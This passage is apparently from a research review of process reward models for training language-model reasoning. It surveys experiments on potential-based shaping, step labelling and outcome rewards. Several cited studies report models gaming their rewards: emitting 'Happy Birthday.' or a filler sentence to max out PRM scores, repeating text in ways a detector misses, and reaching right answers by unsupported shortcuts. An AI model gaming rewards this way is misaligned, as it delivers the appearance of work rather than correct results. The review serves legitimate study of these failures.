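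The potential Φ doesn't have to be accurate. If Φ is the score from a PRM that is often wrong, training may be slower, but the best policy is still the one that gets the most right answers. In the example, each restatement leaves the score at 0.9 and earns no extra reward. The theorem guarantees that the extra reward doesn't change which policy is best, but not that training will find that policy.

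Added-up approvals don't have this form, because a step that changes nothing still earns 0.9. Defining Φ as the total approval so far doesn't solve the problem. Each approval would then be a change in Φ, since every step makes the trace longer and it never returns to an earlier state. But the proof needs all finished traces to have the same potential, and the short solution would end at 4.5 and the padded one at 22.5. *Policy invariance under reward transformations* also proves that, unless one assumes more about the task, any change without this form can make a worse policy come out best, apart from rescaling the whole reward.

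The theorem doesn't cover Delta either. Delta subtracts in the opposite direction, and each step still gets credit for the level of its own score. A natural choice for Φ is the success probability V, which makes each step's reward equal to its usefulness. These rewards add up to the outcome minus the starting probability, so they are a second copy of the reward for a right answer, spread over the steps that led to it.

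Human trainers tend to give rewards that break the theorem's condition. W. Bradley Knox and Peter Stone found that people who trained simulated agents praised more than they criticised. Reaching the goal ended the task and the praise, so an agent that looked far ahead could collect more reward by circling. Mark Ho and colleagues (2019) found that people use praise mainly to communicate which action is right. Their participants' feedback could add up to a positive total around a loop, and a learner that simply maximised reward would repeat that loop. A labeller who marks a line as correct is also communicating something about that line, but a training rule that adds up the marks rewards the model for writing more lines like it.

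### Rewarding milestones

Ng and colleagues also showed how to build potentials from the distance to a goal or the subgoals reached. In *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning Post-Training of Language Models*, Clay, Gollapudi and colleagues (2026) tried a related idea on one problem from the AIME, an American mathematics competition. The task was to count the pairs of integers between −100 and 100 that satisfy 12x² − xy − 6y² = 0.

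The team identified five intermediate results, or milestones, in a correct solution and had a language model check which of them a trace had reached. Later milestones earned much more reward than earlier ones, even when the final answer was wrong, so the model being trained could learn from attempts that would otherwise have earned nothing. A 7-billion-parameter Qwen model solved the problem in 3.9% of attempts before training, 10.2% after training on right answers, and 92.2% after training with the milestone rewards.

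The researchers acknowledge that this was an ideal case, since they trained and tested on the same problem and already knew which steps were useful. A finished trace also keeps its reward for milestones even without a right answer, which the theorem's condition would not allow. In one version of the experiment, they had first trained the model to avoid the correct solution. Its average reward then rose to about 0.6, but it never gave the right answer.

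### Steps with nothing wrong in them

Taking the minimum solved only part of the problem for Cheng and colleagues. After about 270 updates, the share of right answers fell sharply while the PRM's reward kept rising. The model had learned to reply "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing. This happened in every run that relied on the PRM alone. Adding up scores cannot be the cause, because these replies contain almost no steps to score.

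The researchers attribute this failure to the PRM scoring each step from only the text so far, so it cannot tell when a step is the last one. "Thank you." also passes a check for mathematical errors because it contains none, and the lowest step score in a trace cannot show that a necessary step is missing. Checking the answers to a tenth of the problems was enough to keep training stable and gave the best average accuracy, 53.3%.

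Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues (2026) give an even plainer example in *Reward Under Attack*. They trained a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen model on AIME problems using only PRM scores. One of their PRMs was a 7-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues had trained to find the first error in a solution, and its lowest step score became the reward. Within 100 updates, the reward had reached its maximum of 1.0 and accuracy had dropped to zero. The model answered every problem with the sentence "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step," which makes no mathematical claim and so contains no mathematical error for the PRM to find.

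PRMs are also bad at detecting unnecessary steps. For *PRMBench* (Song, Su and colleagues, 2025), researchers had a language model insert various flaws into correct solutions from PRM800K. These flaws include redundant steps, which can be deleted without affecting the solution's correctness, and circular reasoning, which eventually returns to an earlier step. The table shows scores out of 100 for detecting redundant steps, circular reasoning, and statements that contradict known facts.

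| Judge | Redundant steps | Circular reasoning | False statements |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 80.2 | 81.7 | 84.8 |
| Average of 14 open PRMs | 50.5 | 52.9 | 61.5 |
| PRM from Zhang and colleagues (7 billion parameters) | 49.0 | 55.1 | 71.8 |
| PRM from Cheng and colleagues | 49.2 | 55.2 | 71.1 |

The last two PRMs are 13 or 14 points behind people at finding false statements but 31 points behind at finding redundant ones. Much of that difference probably comes from the labels. A PRM that learned to treat neutral steps as acceptable is behaving as trained when it accepts a redundant step, but *PRMBench* counts this as a miss. The labels may not explain the whole difference, because DeepSeek-R1, a general reasoning model that judged steps from instructions and worked examples, scored only 63.0 on redundancy in a smaller sample.

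### When approved behaviour uses up the time

An experiment with video-editing agents separates this problem from the effect of adding up scores. In *When Fine-Grained Credit Assignment Helps and Hurts*, Zhao, Cao and Hu (2026) trained a 9-billion-parameter Qwen model to make sections of film trailers. The model worked in turns, each with some reasoning and usually an action, such as looking at frames from a shot. Another language model, Gemini 3.8 Flash, scored the turns. The training method compared each score only with scores from the same turn in other attempts at the same task, so a longer attempt did not automatically earn a larger reward.

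| Training reward | Turns | Tool calls | Attempts cut off | Overall score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 41.7 | 61.4 | 1.5% | 0.284 |
| Result only | 45.1 | 52.2 | 0.3% | 0.413 |
| Result and turn scores, constant weight | 82.4 | 165.8 | 44.1% | 0.334 |
| Result and turn scores, weight reduced to zero | 56.9 | 99.5 | 6.2% | 0.447 |

With a constant weight on the turn scores, the agent inspected more footage, reasoned at greater length and corrected itself more often, all of which a supervisor would encourage. But late in training it often kept gathering evidence until it ran out of turns or space, without delivering a result. After update 30 the turn scores kept rising while the quality of the results fell. Looking at one more shot is nearly always reasonable when judged by itself, and the harm appears only at the end of the run.

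The effect depended on the task. On the longest one, which involved sound and transitions, even the constant weight scored 0.239, compared with 0.201 for rewarding the result alone. The judge had rated 36% of the untrained model's turns on that task as negative, compared with 9% to 12% on the others. Step judgments seem to help most when many bad steps need removing. When most steps are already acceptable, rewarding them mainly encourages more of them.

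Reducing the weight to zero between updates 20 and 30 kept most of the good habits and gave the best overall score. But the researchers chose that interval after watching the constant-weight run go wrong, so a different task would probably need a different schedule.

Rewarding only results doesn't get rid of empty steps either, because they may not reduce the model's reward. Xie, Kong and colleagues (2025), in *Advancing Reasoning in Diffusion Language Models with Denoising Process Rewards*, studied models that start from masked text and fill it in over many rounds. When trained on right answers alone, these models often produced repetitive or vacuous text in the middle rounds and settled the answer in the last few. Summing step scores would add to the reward for such steps.

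### Style, logic and errors in the scorer

A PRM could misjudge a step even if its labels recorded progress perfectly. Tiwari and colleagues tested two PRMs: the error-finder from Zhang and colleagues, and one from the Skywork family that estimates the probability of success. They edited solutions from ProcessBench and measured how the scores changed. Some edits altered only the style, while others broke the link between the solution and the question or added an unfounded assumption.

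| Edit | Average change, error-finding PRM | Average change, Skywork PRM |
|---|---|---|
| Different wording | −0.01 | −0.02 |
| More words | −0.01 | −0.03 |
| Fewer words | −0.01 | −0.04 |
| New numbers in the question, same solution | −0.85 | −0.45 |
| Unfounded assumption added to a step | −0.78 | −0.15 |
| Unrelated question, same solution | −0.32 | −0.20 |
| Question removed | −0.07 | −0.20 |

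Changes of style had almost no effect on the scores, which is how a PRM should behave. Broken logic had an uneven effect. When the answer was to a completely different question, the score fell by a third of a point or less on average. The paper describes Skywork as the better of the two at detecting this, but the averages in its table suggest the opposite. A PRM whose scores barely change when the question changes cannot be measuring progress towards the answer to that question.

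Tiwari and colleagues conclude that current PRMs detect fluency and do not verify reasoning. That seems too strong for the error-finder, which reacted sharply to mismatched numbers. The conclusion fits the Skywork PRM better, particularly after training. When the team used a smaller Skywork PRM as the only reward, the traces became elaborate and its scores rose from about 0.1 to more than 0.8, but accuracy never got above 4%.

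To find out how much of the gain came from style, the researchers had the trained model attempt new problems, then reworded its solutions without changing the mathematics. The average score was 0.246 for the original model, 0.641 for the trained model and 0.472 for the trained model's reworded solutions, so rewording removed 43% of the gain. This is consistent with the earlier result, because the first test used ordinary solutions, whereas training had pushed the model towards whatever phrasing scored well. The remaining 57% may not reflect better reasoning either, because few answers were right during training.

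The policy in this test could solve almost none of the AIME problems, so the PRM had few good traces to reward. The result shows that a rising PRM score is not evidence of progress, but it doesn't show that PRM rewards are useless for a model that can sometimes succeed. The 7-billion-parameter model in *Stop Summation* gained almost ten points from a PRM before it started outputting birthday greetings.

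Checking answers doesn't always make up for problems that a PRM misses. In one run, Cheng and colleagues combined answer checks with step rewards twice the usual size. At update 361, the model began to produce long, highly repetitive solutions that the answer checker accepted as correct. The PRM did not penalize them because its training data contained no examples of such repetition, and training collapsed four updates later. The researchers tried giving these solutions no reward whenever a program detected the repetition, but this helped little because the model learned to repeat itself in ways the program could not detect.

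## When do people reject steps that would have helped?

People who judge a step without knowing what follows are most likely to reject a useful one when it explores an approach that might lead nowhere, corrects an earlier mistake, or uses valid reasoning they don't understand. A process reward model (PRM) that accepts empty steps wastes computation, but one that rejects useful steps can train a model to stop using a method that works.

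### Guesses, trial cases and abandoned paths

A solver who is stuck may test a small case, guess a pattern or try a method that could fail. Suppose a model has a 40% chance of solving a problem and decides to try a substitution. Half the time the substitution works, and the chance of success rises to 90%. Otherwise the model sees after a few lines that it has failed and goes back, with a 38% chance. The success probability just after the model decides to try it is

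0.5 × 0.90 + 0.5 × 0.38 = 0.64,

so the decision has a usefulness of +0.24. These numbers are invented, but the reasoning holds generally. The decision has the same usefulness in traces where the substitution fails, because rollouts from that point include both outcomes. The drop in V comes later, when the failure appears.

How labellers score an attempt that later fails depends on their instructions. Under the second-phase instructions for PRM800K, they could rate a reasonable attempt Great even if it later failed. Under the much stricter 2022 rule from Uesato and colleagues, any step that the model must undo is a major mistake, which covers most abandoned paths. A labeller who expects a proof would also reject a useful guess, such as 50² in the odd-number sum.

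Researchers can introduce the same bias when they correct rollout labels. Xie and colleagues told their language-model checker to mark a step incorrect if it had a flaw, such as a "misleading direction", that later reasoning corrected. The checker could therefore mark a reasonable attempt incorrect because it failed, even if it was the best thing to try.

It is also hard to tell from the text whether a model was right to abandon a path. *ARBOR* (Li, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied an 8-billion-parameter Qwen model on logic puzzles, the Game of 24 and planning tasks, where a program can check at any point whether a correct solution is still reachable. One existing method treats words such as "alternatively" as signs that the model gave up too soon. Half of the switches this method flagged left paths that could no longer succeed, so penalising those words would discourage justified switches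 as often as premature ones.

Four annotators reviewed the steps that the program had flagged. For switches flagged as premature, the researchers also showed them the state of the puzzle, because the text rarely settled whether the abandoned path could still have worked. Even then, the annotators confirmed only 32% of these switches. Either the program was often wrong, or people still found the switches hard to judge.

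Exploration can also lower accuracy. In *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?*, Feng, Kempe and colleagues (2025) collected 16 traces per question from ten reasoning models and used a language model to mark the steps in abandoned branches. For the same question, traces with a larger share of abandoned steps were less likely to be right, for every model and in both mathematics and science. Deleting the failed branches from traces with wrong answers raised accuracy by 8% to 14%, which suggests that a failed attempt can keep influencing the model after the model has abandoned it.

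The 38% in the example may therefore be too high. If a failed substitution left the model with only a 20% chance, trying it would still have a usefulness of +0.15. If the substitution also worked only one time in ten, its usefulness would be −0.13. The results from Feng and colleagues are a good reason not to reward exploration for its own sake. But they don't show that each abandoned attempt was a bad choice, because the researchers could delete a branch only after it had failed.

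### Mistakes and their corrections

Approval usually matches usefulness when a step is a mistake, but the two can be opposite when a step corrects one. In the odd-number sum, the miscount lowers V from 0.60 to 0.10. If the model then writes "Wait, both ends count, so there are 50 terms with an average of 50", V rises to 0.98. The correction's usefulness is +0.88, the highest of any step in the example. PRM800K's labels stop before the correction, so they contain nothing about recovery, and the 2022 scheme marks it incorrect.

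Rewarding usefulness would not encourage the model to make mistakes just to fix them, because the miscount and its correction add up to +0.38, the same amount the model would have gained by counting correctly the first time. Rewarding each correction without subtracting for the mistake could encourage this.

*Thought Anchors* (Bogdan, Macar and colleagues, 2025) gives a real example of a model recovering from a mistake. A 14-billion-parameter reasoning model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. It first got 20 by counting four binary digits for each hexadecimal digit. But the leading 6 is 110 in binary, which has only three digits, so the right answer is 19. When the researchers sampled 100 continuations from each sentence, the success rate fell steadily from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then jumped at sentence 13, where the model started converting the number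 to decimal. A labeller following the PRM800K rule would have stopped at the wrong 20 and never reached that sentence.

Yang, He and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the First Error*, tested how three existing process reward models (PRMs) handle solutions in which the model that wrote them made a mistake and later corrected it. All the test solutions had correct final answers, but some contained these corrected mistakes.

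| PRM | Judged correct, no mistakes | Judged correct, mistakes later corrected |
|---|---|---|
| Error-finder from Zhang and colleagues | 98% | 88% |
| Math-Shepherd | 79% | 27% |
| Skywork | 93% | 59% |

These drops are a fault only if the PRM is meant to measure whether the solution ends up right. If it is meant to detect wrong steps, a lower score is reasonable, because a solution with a corrected mistake still contains a wrong step.

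Yang and colleagues avoid this problem by labelling the steps after an error separately. They label a step incorrect if it builds on the error, and correct if it repairs the error or starts a new, error-free approach. They had a reasoning model apply these rules and trained a PRM on the results. On 800 long solutions, their PRM reached an F1 of 82.8 for judging steps, compared with 76.8 for the best existing PRM. When choosing among 64 solutions to competition problems, it was correct 81.6% of the time, compared with 77.8% for the next best.

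A PRM trained on labels that ignore recovery is not always too strict. One the team trained on PRM800K accepted 96% of the correct steps in the long solutions, but it also accepted many wrong ones. The Math-Shepherd and Skywork PRMs, which were trained on estimates of success, rejected more than 60% of the correct steps. Part of the reason may be that their training included few long traces.

A PRM can approve a mistake and then reject its correction. In a logic puzzle from the *ARBOR* study, the PRM from Zhang and colleagues approved a deduction that contradicted the model's assumption, then flagged the later step that correctly withdrew the assumption. Annotators confirmed only 9% of the steps that this PRM flagged as unsupported, compared with 78% for the method of Li and colleagues. The gap probably overstates the problem for mathematics, because the PRM was trained on mathematical solutions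 and the test used puzzles and planning tasks.

### Move 37

AlphaGo's 37th move in its second game against Lee Sedol, in March 2016, is the best-known example of a sound move that experts did not understand. AlphaGo placed a stone on the fifth line from the edge, where professionals would normally prefer the third or fourth at that stage of a game. AlphaGo's model of human play put the chance of a human playing the move at about 1 in 10,000. Commentators on the live broadcast at first suspected a mistake, but AlphaGo won the game.

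A professional labelling the move when it was played would probably have rejected it. AlphaGo chose it by a different standard, which David Silver and colleagues described in *Mastering the Game of Go with Deep Neural Networks and Tree Search* (2016). The program searched possible continuations and estimated the chance of winning from each position by averaging a trained network's forecast with the result of a rollout, in which a fast policy played the game out to the end.

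One win does not show how much the move contributed, and AlphaGo's estimates could also be wrong. AlphaGo lost the fourth game after responding badly to Lee's surprising 78th move. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind, wrote at the time that AlphaGo made its mistake at move 79, when its value network still estimated about a 70% chance of winning. The estimate did not drop until around move 87. The value of an unusual move also depends on whether the player knows how to follow it up, so a move that helps AlphaGo may not help an amateur.

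In mathematics, a labeller with enough time can usually check an unfamiliar step. PRM800K's labellers did not have that time, because they had to mark a step Bad if it was slow to check. This is sensible if most strange-looking steps are wrong, but if one in ten is sound, a labeller who rejects them all will be right nine times out of ten and still never approve an unusual step that works. The PRM800K labels don't show how often this happened, because Bad covers both wrong steps and steps that are hard to check. Methods such as MONA reward what an overseer can endorse in advance, so using them means accepting the loss of some unusual steps that would have worked.

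### Which sentences change the answer?

Bogdan and colleagues measured the effect of individual sentences more systematically. They chose ten competition problems that their model solved 25% to 75% of the time and took one correct and one incorrect trace for each. For every sentence, they sampled 100 continuations that kept it and 100 in which the model replaced it. They discarded replacements that meant nearly the same thing as the original, then compared the final answers.

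Sentences that set out a plan, expressed doubt or backtracked changed the answers most. Sentences that recalled facts or did calculations changed them less, probably because the model would have done the same calculation anyway once it had a plan. When the researchers instead interrupted the trace and forced an immediate answer, calculations had the largest effect. This test did not show the importance of sentence 13 in the binary example, because the model had not yet done the conversion that the sentence started.

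This is a problem for step labelling because plans and doubts are the hardest sentences for a labeller to check. A labeller can check whether a calculation is right, but "let me convert this to decimal" contains nothing to verify. For example, the sound plan in PRM800K's greatest-common-factor problem got only a neutral label.

However, the measure records only how much the mix of answers changes, so a sentence that makes a solution wrong can score as high as one that corrects it. The ranking of sentence types is also provisional because it is based on 20 traces from one model.

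Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments be Fake?*, slightly changed the numbers in individual reasoning steps and measured how much the model's confidence in its original answer moved. They tested each step twice, once with the earlier steps intact and once with the numbers in those steps changed too. On competition problems, nearly 60% of the steps written by one 35-billion-parameter Qwen model had almost no effect, as did about 35% of those by the much larger Kimi-K2.6. Some of these steps were self-checks. In one example, the self-check was correct, but the model still used an altered number from earlier in the trace.

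Removing the lowest-scoring half of the steps largely preserved accuracy, while removing high-scoring steps quickly reduced it. When Zhao and colleagues trained a 30-billion-parameter model on shortened traces, its average trace on these problems fell from 732 tokens to 488 and its accuracy stayed at 88%. But like the test in *Thought Anchors*, theirs forces an immediate answer, so it may undervalue plans for the same reason.

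*When Reasoning Traces Become Performative* (2026) reports a similar result. Its method flagged 1,704 steps in 314 traces as empty continuation, and the model's preferred answer never changed during these steps. Some of this stability follows from the method, which seems to flag steps that leave the answer's probability unchanged.

A self-check that changes nothing in one trace may still be worth doing as a general practice, because it helps only when the first answer is wrong. Suppose the first answer is wrong 10% of the time, and a check fixes half of those errors and does no harm otherwise. The check will change nothing in 95% of traces but will raise accuracy by five percentage points. Cutting every check that had no effect in its own trace could therefore be a mistake, unless the model never acts on what its checks find.

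### Traces that readers dislike

Bhambri, Biswas and Kambhampati compared what people think of whole reasoning traces with how well those traces train other models, in *Do Cognitively Interpretable Reasoning Traces Improve LLM Performance?* (2025) and, more fully, in *Interpretable Traces, Unexpected Outcomes* (2025). They fine-tuned four small Llama and Qwen models, with 1 to 8 billion parameters, to imitate reasoning traces and correct answers. Each question listed dated facts about a person and asked which overlapped in time, such as which other employer the person had while working at a particular university.

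The team used four kinds of trace. The first came straight from DeepSeek-R1. Another language model used R1's traces to write the second and third, which were summaries and explanations. A program produced the fourth from a template that named the correct relation between the dates and quoted the relevant fact. For each kind, 25 people read five examples and rated them on a five-point scale. The clarity column averages six ratings of how easy the trace was to predict and follow and how well it fitted the facts.

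| Kind of trace | Clarity (higher is better) | Mental demand (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 3.40 | 4.65 |
| Summary of R1's trace | 4.48 | 2.87 |
| Explanation of R1's trace | 4.28 | 2.92 |
| Correct, from a template | 4.77 | 2.31 |

Training on R1's traces gave the highest accuracy in all four models except the 8-billion-parameter Qwen. Training on the template traces, which people found clearest, gave the lowest accuracy. The smallest Qwen model scored 52.9% when trained on them, 60.3% when trained on answers alone, and 63.9% when trained on deliberately wrong template traces.

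The template may have caused part of this by making that Qwen model commit early to a classification it often got wrong. After training on correct traces, the model named the right relation only 47% of the time. The pattern also varied across datasets. On questions from web searches, training on correct template traces worked better than training on wrong ones, and on a set of simple reading puzzles, training on answers alone worked best. Bhambri and colleagues collected human ratings only for the questions about dates.

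These results show that a trace can be unpleasant to read and still train a model well, but they do not show that people reject useful steps. R1's traces were longer and more rambling than the others, which could explain both the low ratings and the better training. Participants also rated the clarity of the whole trace, not whether they would approve each step, and a person can find a trace exhausting without finding anything wrong in it.

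### Training on traces from other problems

If a trace helped only because its steps helped, training on irrelevant traces should not work. Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) tested this in *Beyond Semantics* by training small models from scratch to find paths through mazes. A*, a standard search algorithm, produced the correct traces, which list the cells it considers and their estimated distances. For a second set of models, the researchers paired each maze and its correct path with the trace from a different maze.

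The models trained on swapped traces did about as well as those trained on correct ones, and sometimes much better. On one type of maze with loops, they solved 89.1%, compared with 56.2% for the models trained on correct traces. None of their traces was valid for the maze they were solving.

*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* (Puduppully, Iyer and colleagues, 2026), a later paper from some of the same researchers, only partly replicated this. It used artificial arithmetic word problems in which a program can check every step. The table compares the two experiments. Its first column covers mazes without loops, and its last covers the hardest arithmetic problems that the models saw in training.

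| Traces used in training | Mazes | Arithmetic, all levels | Arithmetic, hardest level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 79.9% | 100.0% | 98.8% |
| From another problem | 83.3% | 81.7% | 19.9% |
| None | 10.0% | 87.6% | 24.7% |

In arithmetic, irrelevant traces were worse than no traces. They looked harmless on average only because the models could solve short problems without any working. On the hardest problems, accuracy was close to the 15% that a model would get by always answering zero. It's unclear why irrelevant traces helped so much with mazes, because the two experiments used different tasks, model sizes and trace formats.

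A model could still reach the right answer when part of its reasoning trace was unreadable. Puduppully and colleagues trained a model on traces whose opening sentences, about a fifth of each trace, were scrambled. It did as well as a model trained on clean traces, even on problems harder than those in training. All of its own traces failed the program's check because they began with similarly scrambled text. But the remaining sentences were ordinary calculations, and accuracy fell as the researchers scrambled more of them. A rule that accepts only fully valid traces would have rejected every one of these solutions, including the calculations that probably produced the answers.

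Misra, Vinod and Dai (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning Unlearns Corrupted SFT Reasoning*, found that wrong examples can also prepare a model for reinforcement learning. They first had a 1-billion-parameter model imitate eight three-line traces with false sums, such as 655 + 115 = 26, then rewarded it for right answers to grade-school math problems. It solved 69.3% of the test problems within two attempts. With the same reinforcement learning, the model solved 60.7% if it had first imitated thousands of correct solutions, and 35.0% if it had imitated nothing. The model seems to have learned where to put its working and its answer from the false traces, and the arithmetic from the rewards.

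Misra and colleagues also report almost no correlation between accuracy before and after reinforcement learning across their 361 sets of solutions, which were corrupted to varying degrees. This is partly because accuracy varied little after reinforcement learning. Even the worst starting point ended less than two percentage points below the uncorrupted one.

These experiments measure how well a trace works as a training example. This differs from how useful its steps are, because usefulness is defined for a fixed model and training changes the model. The false sums were good training examples, but they would probably lower the chance of success in the middle of a real solution. So when a disliked or irrelevant trace trains a model well, we can't infer that its steps were useful or that people were wrong to reject them. Showing either would take human labels and rollout estimates for the same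 steps in long traces, including the steps after the first error.

### Does training on results make traces harder to read?

If useful reasoning tends to be hard to read, rewarding only results should gradually make traces less readable, and enforcing readability should lower accuracy. Jan Hendrik Kirchner and colleagues at OpenAI found early evidence of both in *Prover-Verifier Games Improve Legibility of LLM Outputs* (2024). They trained models on grade-school problems. When they optimised solutions heavily for right answers alone, people with limited time made nearly twice as many errors checking them. When they instead rewarded solutions that a smaller model could verify, people also found the solutions easier to check, but accuracy rose less than when they rewarded only right answers.

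DeepSeek's 2025 report on R1 describes a similar trade-off. An earlier version, R1-Zero, learned to reason from rewards for correct answers and for following a required format, but its traces were hard to read and mixed languages. The developers then added a reward for staying in one language, which made the traces more readable and slightly reduced performance. This suggests that basic readability requires only a small loss in performance, although a trace in a single language can still be long and confusing.

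More readable reasoning can also come with better accuracy. When Misra and colleagues rewarded their model for right answers without giving it examples to imitate, its traces were poorly formatted. Eight examples fixed the format, and accuracy almost doubled. Small models may gain more from a fixed format than large ones, which often have a usable format already. The shortened traces from Zhao and colleagues also suggest that some of the text that tires readers can be cut without reducing accuracy.

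Rewarding a model for right answers can make its reasoning traces less valid without making them look different. Valmeekam and colleagues gave this kind of training to the maze models that had learned from correct traces. For the model trained on mazes with loops, accuracy on such mazes rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, while the share of correct answers with a valid trace fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The other model also became more accurate, but about 98% of its correct answers on mazes like those it was trained on still had valid traces. It is unclear why the two models differed.

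Bhambri and colleagues suggest separating the trace that a model uses from the explanation that people read. Their ratings support this as a way to improve clarity, since summaries of R1's traces scored more than a point higher than the traces themselves. But people who labelled a summary would be judging a different text from the one the model used, and they couldn't label any useful step that the summary left out.

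## When does approval teach a method that rewarding results would not?

A model can often reach the same answer by more than one method. Training on results strengthens whichever method works most often, while training on approval can also favour a method that people endorse. A small calculation shows when the two kinds of training lead to different methods, and how much accuracy is lost when they do.

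### The price of an approved method

Suppose a model can solve a certain kind of problem by method A, which people approve, or by method B, which they reject. Its reward for each attempt is

reward = success + λ × approval.

Success is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. Approval is also 1 or 0, given once for the whole solution, so a solution earns no extra reward for having more steps. The weight λ sets how much approval counts.

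If both methods succeed 90% of the time, the average reward is 0.90 + λ for A and 0.90 for B, so any positive λ favours A. If λ = 0, the rewards are equal, and which method the model ends up using depends on its earlier tendencies and chance.

If A, the approved method, succeeds 80% of the time and B 90%, A earns more reward only when λ is above 0.10. The model's accuracy is then 10 percentage points lower than it would be with B. If A succeeds more often than B, rewarding right answers already favours A, and approval can only help the model find it sooner.

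The threshold for λ rises when the methods' approval scores are closer together. If a process reward model (PRM) scores A at 0.9 and B at 0.7, λ must be above 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5. But a large weight is risky when the verdicts are clear. With λ = 0.5 and verdicts of 1 and 0, an approved method that succeeds only 41% of the time earns 0.91 and beats B. *Multi-Reward Hacking* (2026) studies this kind of failure, in which training shifts towards the secondary behaviour because of how several rewards are combined.

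All this assumes that the measure of success is accurate. Suppose B passes an automatic check on 90% of the problems but solves only 60%, while A passes on 80% and solves all of those. Switching from B to A then lowers the measured score by 10 points but raises real success by 20. Much of the argument for approval depends on cases like this.

### Equal answers, different working

Uesato and colleagues provided the first evidence in 2022. They gave one model five worked examples, had it write 96 solutions to each problem, and trained it to imitate those that ended in the right answer, over several rounds. They trained another model to imitate the human-written solutions in GSM8K. Final answers take much less writing, at one to four tokens per problem compared with hundreds for a full solution.

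| Training | How the final solution was chosen | Wrong answers | Trace error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers | Majority vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Majority vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Human solutions, then right answers | Majority vote | 20.2% | 12.1% |
| Right answers | Outcome-trained reward model | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Outcome-trained reward model | 14.8% | 4.4% |
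| Scores from an outcome-trained reward model | Outcome-trained reward model | 13.8% | 5.5% |

The first two rows are close to the case of equal success, because the models gave almost the same share of wrong answers. But the model rewarded for right answers was much more likely to reach a right answer through a wrong step than the model trained on human solutions. The human solutions guided how the model worked in a way that the reward for right answers did not. The size of the gap is uncertain because the markers disagreed about many of these traces.

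The last row weakens the case for human step labels. Trace error fell from 12.4% to 5.5% when the researchers trained on the solutions that a reward model scored highest instead of on every solution with a right answer. That reward model had learned only from final answers, but its scores agreed closely with human step labels on these problems, so it supplied something like approval without anyone labeling steps. This may not hold outside mathematics.

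Sound reasoning also made errors easier to catch. The researchers let the models decline the 30% of problems on which the reward model was least confident. This cut the error rate about fivefold, from 14.1% to 2.7%, for the model trained on human solutions with a PRM choosing among its samples. The reduction was about threefold for the model trained on right answers.

### Varying the weight directly

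In *Reward Granularity in RLVR*, Palandye, Glick and Kaul (2026) trained a half-billion-parameter Qwen model on GSM8K and varied how much of the reward came from the steps. The step reward was the share of the model's steps that matched a calculation in the human-written reference solution, minus a penalty for solutions with more than 1.5 times as many steps as the reference. This is a crude stand-in for approval because it gives no credit for a valid route that is not in the reference.

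| Share of reward from steps | Right answers, 1,319 problems | Valid traces, 45 problems |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 53.8% | 18 |
| 10% | 49.3% | Not reported |
| 50% | 57.4% | Not reported |
| 90% | 61.1% | 27 |
| 100% | 63.7% | 10 |

Here, rewarding only the endorsed steps led to a rate of right answers 10 points higher than rewarding the answers did. A small model that often fails learns little from a single reward based on its final answer, while rewards for calculations that matched the reference solution showed which parts of its work were right. The comparison isn't clean, though, because the last calculation in a reference solution normally produces the answer, so the step reward also rewarded right answers.

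The same training gave the fewest valid traces. The model repeated steps, strayed from the problem and contradicted itself, even though many of its calculations matched the reference. The paper's abstract says this model produced more valid steps than the outcome-trained one, but its table shows the opposite. Giving a tenth of the weight to the answer lowered accuracy by 2.6 points and raised the number of valid traces from 10 to 27. With only 45 problems, the difference between 10 and 18 could be chance, but the difference between 10 and 27 is too large for that.

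The 10% row doesn't fit the simple calculation. A little approval should not make a model less accurate unless the approved method is worse, and the other rows suggest it was better. Palandye and colleagues suspect that the two signals conflicted. Variation between training runs could also explain the four-point drop.

### Right answers by shortcuts

If only the answer counts, every step before a right answer gets the same credit. *Step-wise Rubric Rewards for LLM Reasoning* measured the effect in 1,000 solutions by a Qwen model with 8 billion parameters. In solutions with right answers, 18.2% of the steps were wrong but would have been rewarded, and in solutions with wrong answers, 49.9% of the steps were correct but would have been penalised.

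In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model on right answers. Four annotators then examined its solutions with correct answers and sorted their flaws into six kinds. The most common was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x without ruling out x = 0. The most striking was the "miracle step", where the right expression appears with nothing to support it. In one problem, the model had to find every pair of functions that satisfies an equation. It tried two simple pairs, which failed, then produced the correct pair without deriving it, checked it only for n = 1 and presented it as the only solution.

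Memorization probably explains many of these steps. When the researchers had the model answer without reasoning and took its 64 most likely answers, the right one was among them for 83% of the problems whose solutions had miracle steps, compared with 63% of those whose solutions had other flaws. On the AIME competition, where the answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, 64 random guesses would include the right one about 6% of the time. When only the answer is rewarded, a model that has memorized it can write almost any reasoning and still be rewarded.

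Mang and colleagues then trained the same base model with a different reward. A second model scored each complete solution against a rubric written for that problem, which penalised unsupported jumps. Miracle steps fell by 71%. On the 2024 AIME, the share of problems with at least one correct and soundly argued solution in 1,024 attempts rose from 26.7% to 62.6%. The share with at least one right answer, whether or not the argument was sound, rose from 57.9% to 83.9%. The reward for answers had left the shortcuts in place even though they were not the better method, since the model found more right answers when it took fewer of them. Because the model had 1,024 attempts at each problem, however, the AIME figures show what it can occasionally do rather than how it usually reasons.

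Stronger models take shortcuts too. In *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026) studied eleven models on hard problems in mathematics, physics and chemistry. They counted a solution as a shortcut if it used guessing, searching or recall in place of the step the problem was meant to test. Specialists with doctorates labelled 300 solutions, and a panel of three language models, tuned to match those labels, judged the rest. The panel flagged 2.2% of solutions to textbook problems, 28.3% of those to competition problems and 37.4% of those to Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard expert questions. Among answers that counted as correct on the harder problems, the share reached by shortcuts ranged from 8.2% for Gemini 3.1 Pro to 44.1% for GPT-4.1 (an older model included as a weak reference), with GPT-5.5 at 21.0%.

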